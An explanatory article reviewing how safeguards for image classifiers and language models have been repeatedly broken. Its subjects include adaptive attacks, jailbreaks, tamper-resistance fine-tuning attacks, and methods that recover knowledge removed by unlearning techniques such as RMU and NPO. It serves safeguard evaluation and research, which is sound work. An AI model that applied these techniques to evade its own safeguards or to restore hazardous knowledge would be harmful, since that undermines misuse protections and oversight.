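# Repeatedly broken safeguards for language models, and how far to trust one that is still unbroken

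## The pattern first seen in defenses against adversarial examples

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The companies and researchers who build these models also build safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop people from misusing a model or the text it produces. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers published several kinds of safeguard with strong test results, and other researchers then broke them. Breaking a safeguard means showing that it fails under a stated threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, can access, can spend and is trying to achieve.

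Much the same thing had already happened with image classifiers, programs that label a picture as, for example, "cat" or "truck". Researchers proposed one safeguard after another (called "defenses" in the older literature) against tiny, deliberate changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. Most of these defenses soon failed. Images are the easier case to learn from because the attacker's goal and limits can be stated in one line of mathematics.

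Both kinds of program are neural networks. A network's weights are numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed while the model is in use; a large language model has billions of them. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, so they change with each input. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. It changes the weights and can add new behavior or remove existing behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can read the activations, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs.

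### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model fail, though it is very close to one the model handles correctly. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that the classifier GoogLeNet labeled correctly and changed its pixel values by about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The altered copy looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labeled it a gibbon (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 survey).

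Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with simple arithmetic. A network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, every shift raises the sum. If the weights have an average size of m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and 150,000 inputs, roughly the number of color values in a small photograph, the sum rises by 10.5, although no single input has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because its effects mostly cancel.

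In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared random noise with changes designed to cause errors. On one small network for reading handwritten digits, random noise of size 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) caused no errors, while designed changes averaging only 0.058 caused errors on every image. Testing with random noise alone would have missed this weakness.

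### Robustness as a minimum over attacks

Ordinary accuracy is an average over the inputs that happen to turn up. An attacker does not sample inputs at random, though, and will use whatever works, so a claim of robustness is a claim about the strongest attack that the threat model allows. Let s(a, x) equal 1 if the classifier still gives the right label after attack a has altered image x, and 0 if it does not. Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, for instance every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range. Then

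robust accuracy R(A) = the average over images x of [ the minimum over a in A of s(a, x) ].

A tester can run only a finite subset T of the attacks in A, and so measures R(T) rather than R(A). Because R is a minimum over attacks, adding more attacks can lower it but never raise it, so R(A) ≤ R(T) for any T. A thousand failed attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robustness, and the true value may be anywhere below it.

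*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a network's accuracy under increasingly strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures, the network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack, and 45.8% under a twenty-step version of the same attack. All these figures are correct measurements, but each is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the strongest attack it might face. Someone relying on the network would want to know that accuracy, and only the last figure comes at all close to it.

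Evaluators should take the worst result across all attacks for each image, then average over the images. If one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half, robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them for each image.

A mathematical proof can supply the missing lower bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested a handwritten-digit classifier that had been proven to keep at least 93.32% accuracy. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true accuracy under attack is known to within a percentage point. Such proofs are rare and narrow. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the best-known method of obtaining them typically covers only changes so small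 that an attacker can make larger ones without a person noticing. For nearly all other defenses, the only evidence of robustness is that the attacks tried against them failed.

### Nine defenses, then thirteen

In 2018 three researchers went through a whole conference's worth of that evidence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took the nine defense papers accepted at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. They circumvented six of those seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model that its own authors had chosen. (Later summaries sometimes count all seven as circumvented. On the seventh, the attack succeeded only 45% of the time.)

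A gradient is a list of slopes, one per pixel, each measuring how much the classifier's error would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. The standard attack computes the gradient, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeats. A defense with obfuscated gradients makes those slopes useless. Some of these defenses use operations that have no meaningful slope, some add randomness so that the gradient differs each time it is computed, and some pass the image through so many repeated computations that the slopes shrink to nothing or become extremely large. The search then stalls, and the tester records a failed attack. But the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who can estimate the direction some other way will find them.

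Thermometer encoding is the clearest of the seven cases. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A slight change in the pixel usually flips no digit, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The designers built an attack for this encoding, trained the network against it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 0.031.

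Their own paper contained a sign that its white-box attack was weak. A black-box attack, which used images altered to fool a different network, did more damage, cutting accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a good white-box attack should have done at least as well. Athalye and colleagues left the encoding in place but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp when working out which way to search, and accuracy fell to 30%. The same training method without any encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool, because the network had been trained against a weak attack.

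In another of the seven papers, the designers of a randomized defense ruled out a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over samples of the randomness instead of covering every case, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. People who estimate how much computation an attack needs tend to assume the attacker will use the method they have in mind.

This work gave "adaptive attack" its standard meaning, which is an attack designed after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how it works, and limited only by the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no defenses were tested adaptively by their own authors in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of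 them.

This result is the more troubling of the two because almost all of these designers had tried to follow the new rules. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. In most cases, these attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. Two years after the ICLR study, one of the thirteen defenses still used a component whose stated purpose was to mask gradients. Croce and Hein tested that defense with four attacks. One fooled the network on no additional images, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while another cut it to 20.44%.

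The 2018 study covered every paper at one conference that met its criteria, so seven in nine is a fair figure for that year's defenses. Thirteen out of thirteen is not a failure rate for defenses in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, though they did not drop any after seeing the results. They objected that the published tests could not show whether the underlying techniques helped, but did not call the techniques worthless.

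### The defense that bent

The claims of two of the nine ICLR defenses held up, and both defenses were forms of adversarial training. This method generates adversarial examples against the current network during training, and trains the network on them until it labels them correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as two nested problems, an inner search for the most damaging change to the input and an outer adjustment of the weights to reduce that damage. Adversarial training uses the search to find weak points and reduce them, while an obfuscated gradient interferes with the search.

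Defenses against adversarial examples have often proved weaker under later attacks than first reported. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, against more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without a random component, 48 were less accurate under attack than reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30.

| Defense, as Croce and Hein label it | Test images | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
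|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al. 2018 (adversarial training) | CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and Xu 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Pang et al. 2020 (without adversarial training) | CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Taghanaki et al. 2019 | Handwritten digits | 64.25% | 0.00% |

Adversarial training lost three percentage points of accuracy, while other defenses lost all of theirs, and several defenses reported to beat it turned out to be clearly worse. It has since improved. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for models built to resist adversarial examples, the top CIFAR-10 entry has 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. Another entry would have ranked first with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack designed for its particular mechanism reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

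The record therefore includes some success, but it is limited. Changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value still fool the best model on about a fifth of the images in a dataset of tiny pictures, even though its training used 300 million additional synthetic images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that the method scales poorly with model size, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and does not protect against kinds of change left out of training.

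### Four steps, and their return in language models

The defenses that collapsed went through roughly the same sequence:

1. Someone proposes a new mechanism, with a plausible account of why it should stop attacks.
2. The mechanism scores well against static attacks, meaning attacks fixed in advance and not adjusted to the safeguard under test.
3. Someone else, usually outside the original team, designs an adaptive attack.
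4. Measured robustness collapses, often to the level of an unprotected model.

By 2020 the second step often included an adaptive test that the designers ran themselves but that was too weak to be informative. This variation deserves particular attention because it looks like good practice on paper.

The same sequence has recurred with language models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested language models attacking other language models that acted as agents in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round, and 7.9–16.8% of the time when the attacker could read the defender's earlier replies and change its approach over 15 rounds. Some of that rise comes from having fifteen tries instead of one. Pooling three attacking models produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker found alone, with three times the budget,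 which again illustrates that robustness is a minimum over attacks. Static tests can also rank defenses wrongly. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), static and adaptive tests on one model disagreed about which of two defenses was stronger.

Testing is also harder than it was for images. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the problems have become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Image attacks could be held to a rule such as "no pixel value moves by more than 8/255", but no comparable rule determines whether a paragraph gives dangerous help. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicted that outside tests would become rarer because attacking a large model costs so much more. Large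 outside tests still happen. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve language-model safeguards, most of them more than 90% of the time. But attacks are still expensive, so any single safeguard may be unbroken only because nobody has seriously tried to break it.

The safeguards examined from here on work at different stages of a model's development and use. Filtering the training data removes hazardous documents before the model learns from them. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Deletion audits check whether a person's data still influences a model after a request to remove it. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive fine-tuning by anyone who downloads the weights. Circuit breakers and related methods disrupt or flag the activation patterns that go with harmful output.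 Text watermarks place a statistical signal in generated text so that a detector can recognize it later, while AI-text detectors try to recognize generated text without such a signal. Layered classifiers are separate models that screen the inputs and outputs of a model running on its owner's servers.

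## First step: write down what the safeguard claims and against whom

Some residential safes carry a TL-15 rating, which certifies that they can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A burglar who gets in after an hour has not shown that the rating was wrong. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, apply this comparison to open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. They argue that anyone who publishes a safeguard should either test it against everything an attacker could do to the model, or state which attackers it should stop and test it against those.

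Claims about language model safeguards rarely come with a limit as exact as the one on pixel changes, and readers can easily assume they cover more than was tested. An evaluator should therefore write the claim down before looking at any attack, recording the protected property, the attacker's access, the attacker's budget and data, the measure of success, and the loss of usefulness at which an attack no longer counts.

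### Filling in the record

A model that does not explain something dangerous may be refusing to, may be unable to when asked, or may no longer have the knowledge in its weights. Someone who sees only the model's answers often cannot tell which is true.

The phrase "for hosted models" does not fully specify what an attacker can do, because companies offer different kinds of access to the models they run on their own servers. Some let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Some have also let users write the opening words of the model's reply (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*).

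*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of how to specify an attacker's budget. Its safeguard, TAR, is meant to keep working after an attacker fine-tunes the model. The paper assumes the attacker has enough computing power for roughly 500 steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights to fit one batch of text. It excludes anyone who could spend a large share of the model's original training cost, since they could train a model without safeguards instead. The attacker's data also matters, because training on enough hazardous text will teach hazardous facts to almost any model.

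The usual test of a safeguard against hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity on which guessing scores 25%. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced it as a proxy so that researchers could test for dangerous knowledge without publishing any. How testers combine the scores matters as much as the benchmark. TAR's score on the biology questions after attack is 35.2% averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks, but a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best.

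Both safeguards and attacks can make a model less useful. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that overwriting the weights with noise would resist tampering very well but leave nothing worth using. Another safeguard, SEAM, relies on attacks damaging the model. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), it causes harmful fine-tuning to backfire instead of resisting it. Whether an attack on SEAM counts as a break therefore depends on how well the model still works afterwards. TAR's threat model sets no minimum for how well the model must work after an attack. The attacker's only aim is to make the model as unsafe as possible within the compute limit.

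The record also needs a date, because claims change. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the current version claims hundreds.

### What six kinds of safeguard claim

The entries for unlearning, tamper resistance and activation-based safeguards each come from a paper that introduced a prominent method of that kind. Claims about data deletion, watermarks and hosted classifiers vary more between systems, so those rows give the usual form of the claim.

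| Safeguard | Protected property | Attacker's access, budget and data | Measure of success | Check on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU, Li and colleagues) | The model lacks hazardous knowledge, even if someone gets past its refusals | Inputs and outputs of a hosted model; no stated budget | WMDP accuracy close to 25% | General-knowledge and conversation tests |
| Data deletion (usual form) | The model behaves like one retrained without the person's records | Varies, from queries alone to full access | How well a test can guess whether the records were in the training data | Accuracy on the remaining data |
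| Tamper resistance (TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues) | Hazardous knowledge stays out of reach after fine-tuning | Full access to weights; fine-tuning only, for example 500 steps | WMDP accuracy after attack, averaged over up to 26 attacks | Accuracy on harmless subjects, which falls by 10.6 points on average |
| Activation-based (circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues) | The model does not produce harmful content | Attacks not seen in training, in single-turn conversations; no stated budget | Share of harmful requests that the model fulfills | General-knowledge and conversation tests, which fall by less than 1% |
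| Text watermark (usual form) | A detector recognizes the model's text and rarely flags human text | Can rewrite the text, but lacks the secret key | Detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms | Rewritten text must keep its meaning and quality |
| Hosted classifiers (usual form) | No single reusable method unlocks most harmful requests in a domain | Inputs and outputs only; often a set number of hours or attempts | Number of harmful requests answered in useful detail | Refusals of harmless requests; added computing cost |

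Two of these rows are easy to confuse because researchers call both "unlearning". In privacy work, the term means removing the influence of particular records, such as one person's medical images, while in work on misuse it means removing a whole field of dangerous knowledge, whichever documents it came from. Qi and colleagues treat these as distinct concepts.

The circuit-breaker claim is the hardest to state precisely. In the introduction, Zou and colleagues call their method "attack-agnostic" on the grounds that it acts on the internal patterns behind harmful output rather than on any particular attack. In the conclusion, they limit the claim to single-turn conversations and content that the model should never produce. An evaluator should record both versions, because people are likely to rely on the broad one, while the evidence supports at most the narrow one.

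### Three things a successful attack can mean

Once the safeguard's claim and threat model are written down, a successful attack means one of three things: the claim fails under its own threat model, the claim stands but an attacker outside that threat model succeeds, or the test is not relevant to the claim.

TAR's original claim failed under its own threat model. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the fine-tuning attacks that TAR's designers had already tried. They used the designers' code, with no extra access, data or computing power, and ran each attack five times, changing only the random order of the training examples. The designers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third worked only partly, reaching about 45% on the biology questions. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's score before the safeguard was applied.

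Those runs lasted 1,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that results at that length vary with the order of the examples, but reported that they stay consistent at 500 steps, the figure in their revised threat model. The reruns therefore refute the original claim of 5,000 steps but not the revised one, which is new and needs its own outside tests.

TAR also shows how a claim can remain true while an attacker outside its scope succeeds. The claim covers only fine-tuning and explicitly excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's safeguards. If someone jailbreaks a TAR model, the claim about fine-tuning is still true, but it may no longer be of much use. For someone deciding whether to release a model, this matters about as much as a refutation would. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tamper resistance should cover more than fine-tuning, because people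 who run an open-weight model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources. The attacker outside TAR's threat model therefore needs less than the one inside it, although attackers outside a threat model are commonly called "stronger".

Some tests are irrelevant to the safeguard's claim. Zou and colleagues give the example of someone using a vision-and-language model with circuit breakers to label pictures. An attacker could alter a picture so that the model gives the wrong label, but no label is harmful in itself, and circuit breakers exist only to prevent harmful content.

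Favorable results can be irrelevant in the same way. Zou and colleagues also tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and stop the model when they detect harmful output. The probes did nearly as well as circuit breakers, but the attackers in that test did not know about the probes or try to evade them, so the results support a claim only about unaware attackers.

### RMU, and the claim that its authors did not make

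RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Li and colleagues designed it for hosted models, where attackers see the output and its probabilities but not the activations. An early version of the paper presented a slightly different form of the method, called CUT. In one seven-billion-parameter model, CUT reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, but reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

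In an appendix, the unlearning paper reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on cybersecurity text restored its performance on the cybersecurity questions. The paper acknowledges that attackers could "trivially" reintroduce the information into any model with downloadable weights.

Their threat model does cover one kind of fine-tuning, the kind that customers do through a company's own service. They argue that the company can reapply unlearning to the customized model before putting it into use. Summaries of the claim can easily omit this condition, but the appendix gives good reason to think that a company that skipped the step would lose the protection.

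Li and colleagues also made stronger claims in the paper. They trained simple classifiers to find the right answers in the unlearned model's activations, and the classifiers did barely better than chance. They took this to suggest that the method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". They also argued that an unlearned model would be safe even if jailbroken, because it would lack the knowledge the attacker wanted. A reader could reasonably conclude from these claims that unlearning had removed the knowledge.

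The unlearning method RMU did not remove the targeted knowledge from the model. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) brought an RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9% back to 64.7% by altering its activations, without further training. The model could not have learned the answers during the attack, so they must have been in its weights all along. But the attack needs white-box access, and Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU assumes attackers have only black-box access. Their result therefore does not refute the claim that people who can only send text to a hosted model will fail to extract the knowledge.

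Another of their results comes closer to doing so. They found pieces of text that raised accuracy to 53.9% when placed in front of a question. Finding such text took white-box access, but anyone who can send the model a prompt can use it. An attacker without the weights would have to find it some other way, perhaps by working on a similar model. Li and colleagues had tried a related attack on just one question from each of two subjects, and it had failed. Their claim about hosted models has therefore not been disproved, but it has less support than it seemed to have in 2024.

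This case also shows why the record must state how success is measured. According to Łucki and colleagues, the text that best restored multiple-choice accuracy did not necessarily restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. Such text breaks the safeguard if the protected property is "scores no better than guessing", but may not if the property is "gives no practical help to an attacker".

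### The dispute over white-box tests of hosted models

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that attacks on weights and internal states apply only to open-weight models, because users of closed models can't access either. The argument against white-box tests of safeguards for hosted models is that a successful attack doesn't show that a user could break the safeguard without that access.

Zou and colleagues took a similar position on an attack that directly sets the numbers a model computes from its input words, without finding words that produce them. They called this "unrealistically strong" for language models, but ran it and reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% on two models with circuit breakers. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) improved the attack and reached 100% on both models. They agreed that the attack is unrealistic for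 proprietary models and recommended it only as a sanity check.

This test works as a check because almost no model should pass it. The improved attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three ordinary models without circuit breakers. A test that every model fails cannot rank safeguards, but if a model appears to pass, the attack was probably weak. The black-box result on thermometer encoding was a similar warning. Zou and colleagues had published figures for this attacker, so the new result refutes those figures even if the attacker is unrealistic.

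The argument for white-box tests is stronger when the claim is about mechanism. If a company says that its model no longer contains some knowledge, black-box tests cannot establish that, because a model in which the knowledge is well hidden would give the same answers. Łucki and colleagues argue that this mismatch between goal and test can make unlearning look successful when the knowledge is still in the weights. The distinction matters even for a hosted model, because hidden knowledge can come out once someone finds an input that reveals it.

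Defenders add that the owner of a hosted model may later publish its weights, or someone may steal them, and neither event can be undone.

Both sides are right about different claims, and the notation for robust accuracy shows why. White-box access only adds to the attacks available, so

R(white-box attacks) ≤ R(black-box attacks).

A safeguard that resists attackers with white-box access to the model's weights must also resist attackers who can only type into a hosted model, but one that fails against the first group may still hold against the second. A white-box break can therefore refute a claim about what the weights contain or what would happen if they leaked. It can't by itself refute a claim about people typing into a hosted model, though it is a good reason to look for a text-only attack that does the same thing.

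A company that relies on the narrower claim assumes it can keep the weights secret, and that assumption belongs in the record under the attacker's access. If the company later publishes the weights, its black-box results no longer cover the attackers it faces, and the safeguard needs a new record and new tests.

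## Testing whether unlearned knowledge comes back

The doubt about RMU applies to every unlearning method. To find out whether a method has removed knowledge or only hidden it, testers need a definition of successful unlearning and a way to try to bring the knowledge back.

The definition is older than language models. Let D be all the training data and F the forget set, meaning the part of D whose influence should go. Ideally, nobody could tell the unlearned model from a model trained from scratch without F. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models, and the comparison has to be between probability distributions. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, state the ideal in a form that comes down to

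distance( Unlearn(Train(D), F), Train(D without F) ) ≤ τ,

where τ is the tolerance. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so most methods adjust the weights of the existing one.

### Three ways of making a model forget

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a benchmark study of twelve methods, describe them all with one template. Each method looks for weights θ that minimize

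forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss is computed on the forget set and the retain loss on a retain set, a sample of text whose influence should stay. The number λ sets how much the retain loss counts.

Gradient ascent is the simplest choice. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to text y after text x. Ordinary training raises log π(y|x). Gradient ascent uses log π(y|x) as the forget loss, so minimizing it makes the forget-set text less likely, while ordinary training on the retain set is meant to preserve everything else. Because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, the loss can always fall further, and the model often ends up producing nonsense.

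Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Its forget loss is

−(2/β) × log σ( −β × log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] ),

where π₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a setting, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies each push by 2σ(β × log[π/π₀]). This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks toward 0 as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it is down to about 0.4 once the text is a million times less likely than before.

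RMU works on activations instead of output probabilities. For each token t (a word or word fragment), let M(t) be the activations at a chosen layer and M₀(t) the same activations in the original model. Before training starts, RMU picks a random direction u and a scale c. Then

forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²,

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖².

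The first term moves activations on hazardous text toward a meaningless point, and the second keeps other activations where they were. According to Łucki and colleagues, the result behaves much like a switch, distorting the activations for the rest of the prompt once the model detects a hazardous concept.

None of these losses depends on how the model behaves after retraining. Gradient ascent and NPO penalize the model for producing certain text, and RMU penalizes it for having usable activations on certain topics. A model could do well on all three losses with the facts still in its weights.

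### Relearning from harmless text

If an unlearned model still contains the facts, a little related training might bring them back. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* They assumed an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model, either by downloading it or through a company's fine-tuning service, but has neither the original model nor any text that contains the answers.

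In one test, researchers made Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model, forget material about the Harry Potter books. They then fine-tuned it on excerpts from that material, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". Asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before the fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" after it. In this test and a similar one about invented authors, fine-tuning recovered the missing name or book title more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been light. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

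For hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on general paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that none contained an answer to a test question. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B, another open-weight model, averaged 5.92 before unlearning. Gradient ascent cut this to 1.67 and NPO to 1. Fine-tuning raised the averages to 5.2 and 5.08, respectively. GPT-4 graded how relevant the replies looked, so an expert might not find the recovered answers correct.

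In those runs, the unlearning had trained only a small set of added weights, and Hu and colleagues found this kind of unlearning especially easy to reverse. But unlearning that trained all the weights could also be reversed. A model unlearned that way by gradient ascent went from 1.27 to 6.2.

A toy experiment suggests why so little is needed. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred as a pair, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". This text never included "Mark", but the model began producing the pair again, and how often depended on how strongly the original data had linked the two names. The longest fine-tuning run restored the pair in 100% of tests when it had appeared seven times in the original data, 23% when it had appeared three times,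 and 0% when it had appeared once.

Their explanation is that these unlearning losses make each token less likely given the tokens before it, but leave the association between tokens intact. Once "Anthony" is likely again, "Mark" follows. Fine-tuning also restored the pair more often when the data was more closely related to it. Lists of women's names restored it in 20% of tests, and gibberish in 9%.

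RMU was a partial exception. Relearning worked much better on it when the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered. Even then, Hu and colleagues could not effectively restore the model's ability to complete sentences on the forgotten topics, although its multiple-choice answers returned easily.

### Six attempts at recovery, with refusal training for comparison

Łucki and colleagues decided in advance that unlearning would count as a failure if anyone could recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the target. They tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that the method's designers had released, and trained the NPO version themselves.

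They also trained a third version simply to refuse, using direct preference optimization (DPO). This method uses pairs of replies, here a refusal and the correct answer, and trains the model to prefer one, here the refusal. (NPO is the DPO loss without the term for the preferred reply.) Before any of this training, the model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

| What the testers did | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
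|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Read answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuned on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuned on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removed certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Put optimized text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleted between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

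In the first row, refusal training produced a lower score than either unlearning method, although researchers do not generally think it removes knowledge. The test took whichever of the four options the model rated most probable, so it did not count refusals as ignorance. A WMDP score near 25% therefore does not show whether a model has lost the knowledge or been trained to withhold it.

The fine-tuning results are the most practical ones for an open-weight model. The retain set consists of general biology and by definition does not overlap with the forget set, but ten examples from it undid nearly all of RMU's effect. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell by less than two percentage points. With a thousand retain-set examples, the lost accuracy returned in full for all three methods. (Whether such tests re-teach the knowledge is a fair question, though one that is harder to raise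 about the attacks that leave the weights alone.)

RMU was easier to undo than refusal training in every test except one, in which the testers tried to read answers from the intermediate layers. Their accuracy stayed close to chance with RMU but was well above chance with the refusing model. RMU's designers had run a similar test and taken the result as a sign that the knowledge was really gone. The direction-removal result suggests another explanation. RMU retrains some of the lower layers to produce noise when a hazardous topic appears, so the layers above never receive usable input and there is no answer to read. Removing the noise restores accuracy to its original level.

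The noise also misled testers who used GCG, a standard automated search for text that jailbreaks a model. Earlier studies had reported that GCG did not work on RMU. Łucki and colleagues warn that this kind of noise disrupts the usual versions of the search, so a failed search is weak evidence that no suitable text exists. They adapted the search to RMU and found text that worked across questions. Testers of image classifiers had made much the same mistake with obfuscated gradients.

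Łucki and colleagues conclude that the unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, as refusal training does. The same kinds of intervention, including some that don't change the weights, reverse both unlearning and refusal training.

Removing directions worked best when the testers could compare the unlearned model with the original, but an attacker who has the original does not need to attack the unlearned version. The testers also devised a way to remove directions without the original. Some of the optimized text got the RMU model to converse about WMDP topics again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

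NPO was more resistant than RMU and DPO to every attack that changed the model or its input, and Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in it. But their NPO model also lost six points on MMLU, while their RMU model lost one.

### Broken models and badly formatted answers

Fan and colleagues give a reason to be less impressed by NPO. Most WMDP testing uses multiple-choice questions, so they also had models answer in their own words and measured how often the reply implied the correct answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share was 70% before unlearning, 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. On their sample question, though, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string instead of giving a wrong answer or saying that it did not know.

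The damage extended to harmless tasks. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the NPO and RMU versions had similar MMLU scores, 72% and 76%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution, RMU scored 90% and NPO scored 0%. Fan and colleagues suggest that NPO-like methods may resist jailbreaks partly because they damage the model's ability to write anything. This damage could also explain some of NPO's advantage in the earlier tests, although Łucki and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a different NPO model.

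Answer format can also make recovery look greater than it is. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods with ordinary rewordings and additions to the prompt, without access to the weights. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were a plain A, B, C or D, and about 40% of those were correct. A prompt can therefore raise the model's score by getting it to reply in the right format, without bringing back any knowledge. Jang and colleagues think this explains many of the recoveries reported earlier.

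In these tests, accuracy barely changed for models trained with RMU, TAR and several other unlearning methods. Only ELM, which trains the model to respond as a novice would, clearly failed. Adding one type of irrelevant text raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%.

These results somewhat support RMU's original claim about hosted models, but the prompts were a static attack. Text that Łucki and colleagues optimized with white-box access worked far better on the same base model.

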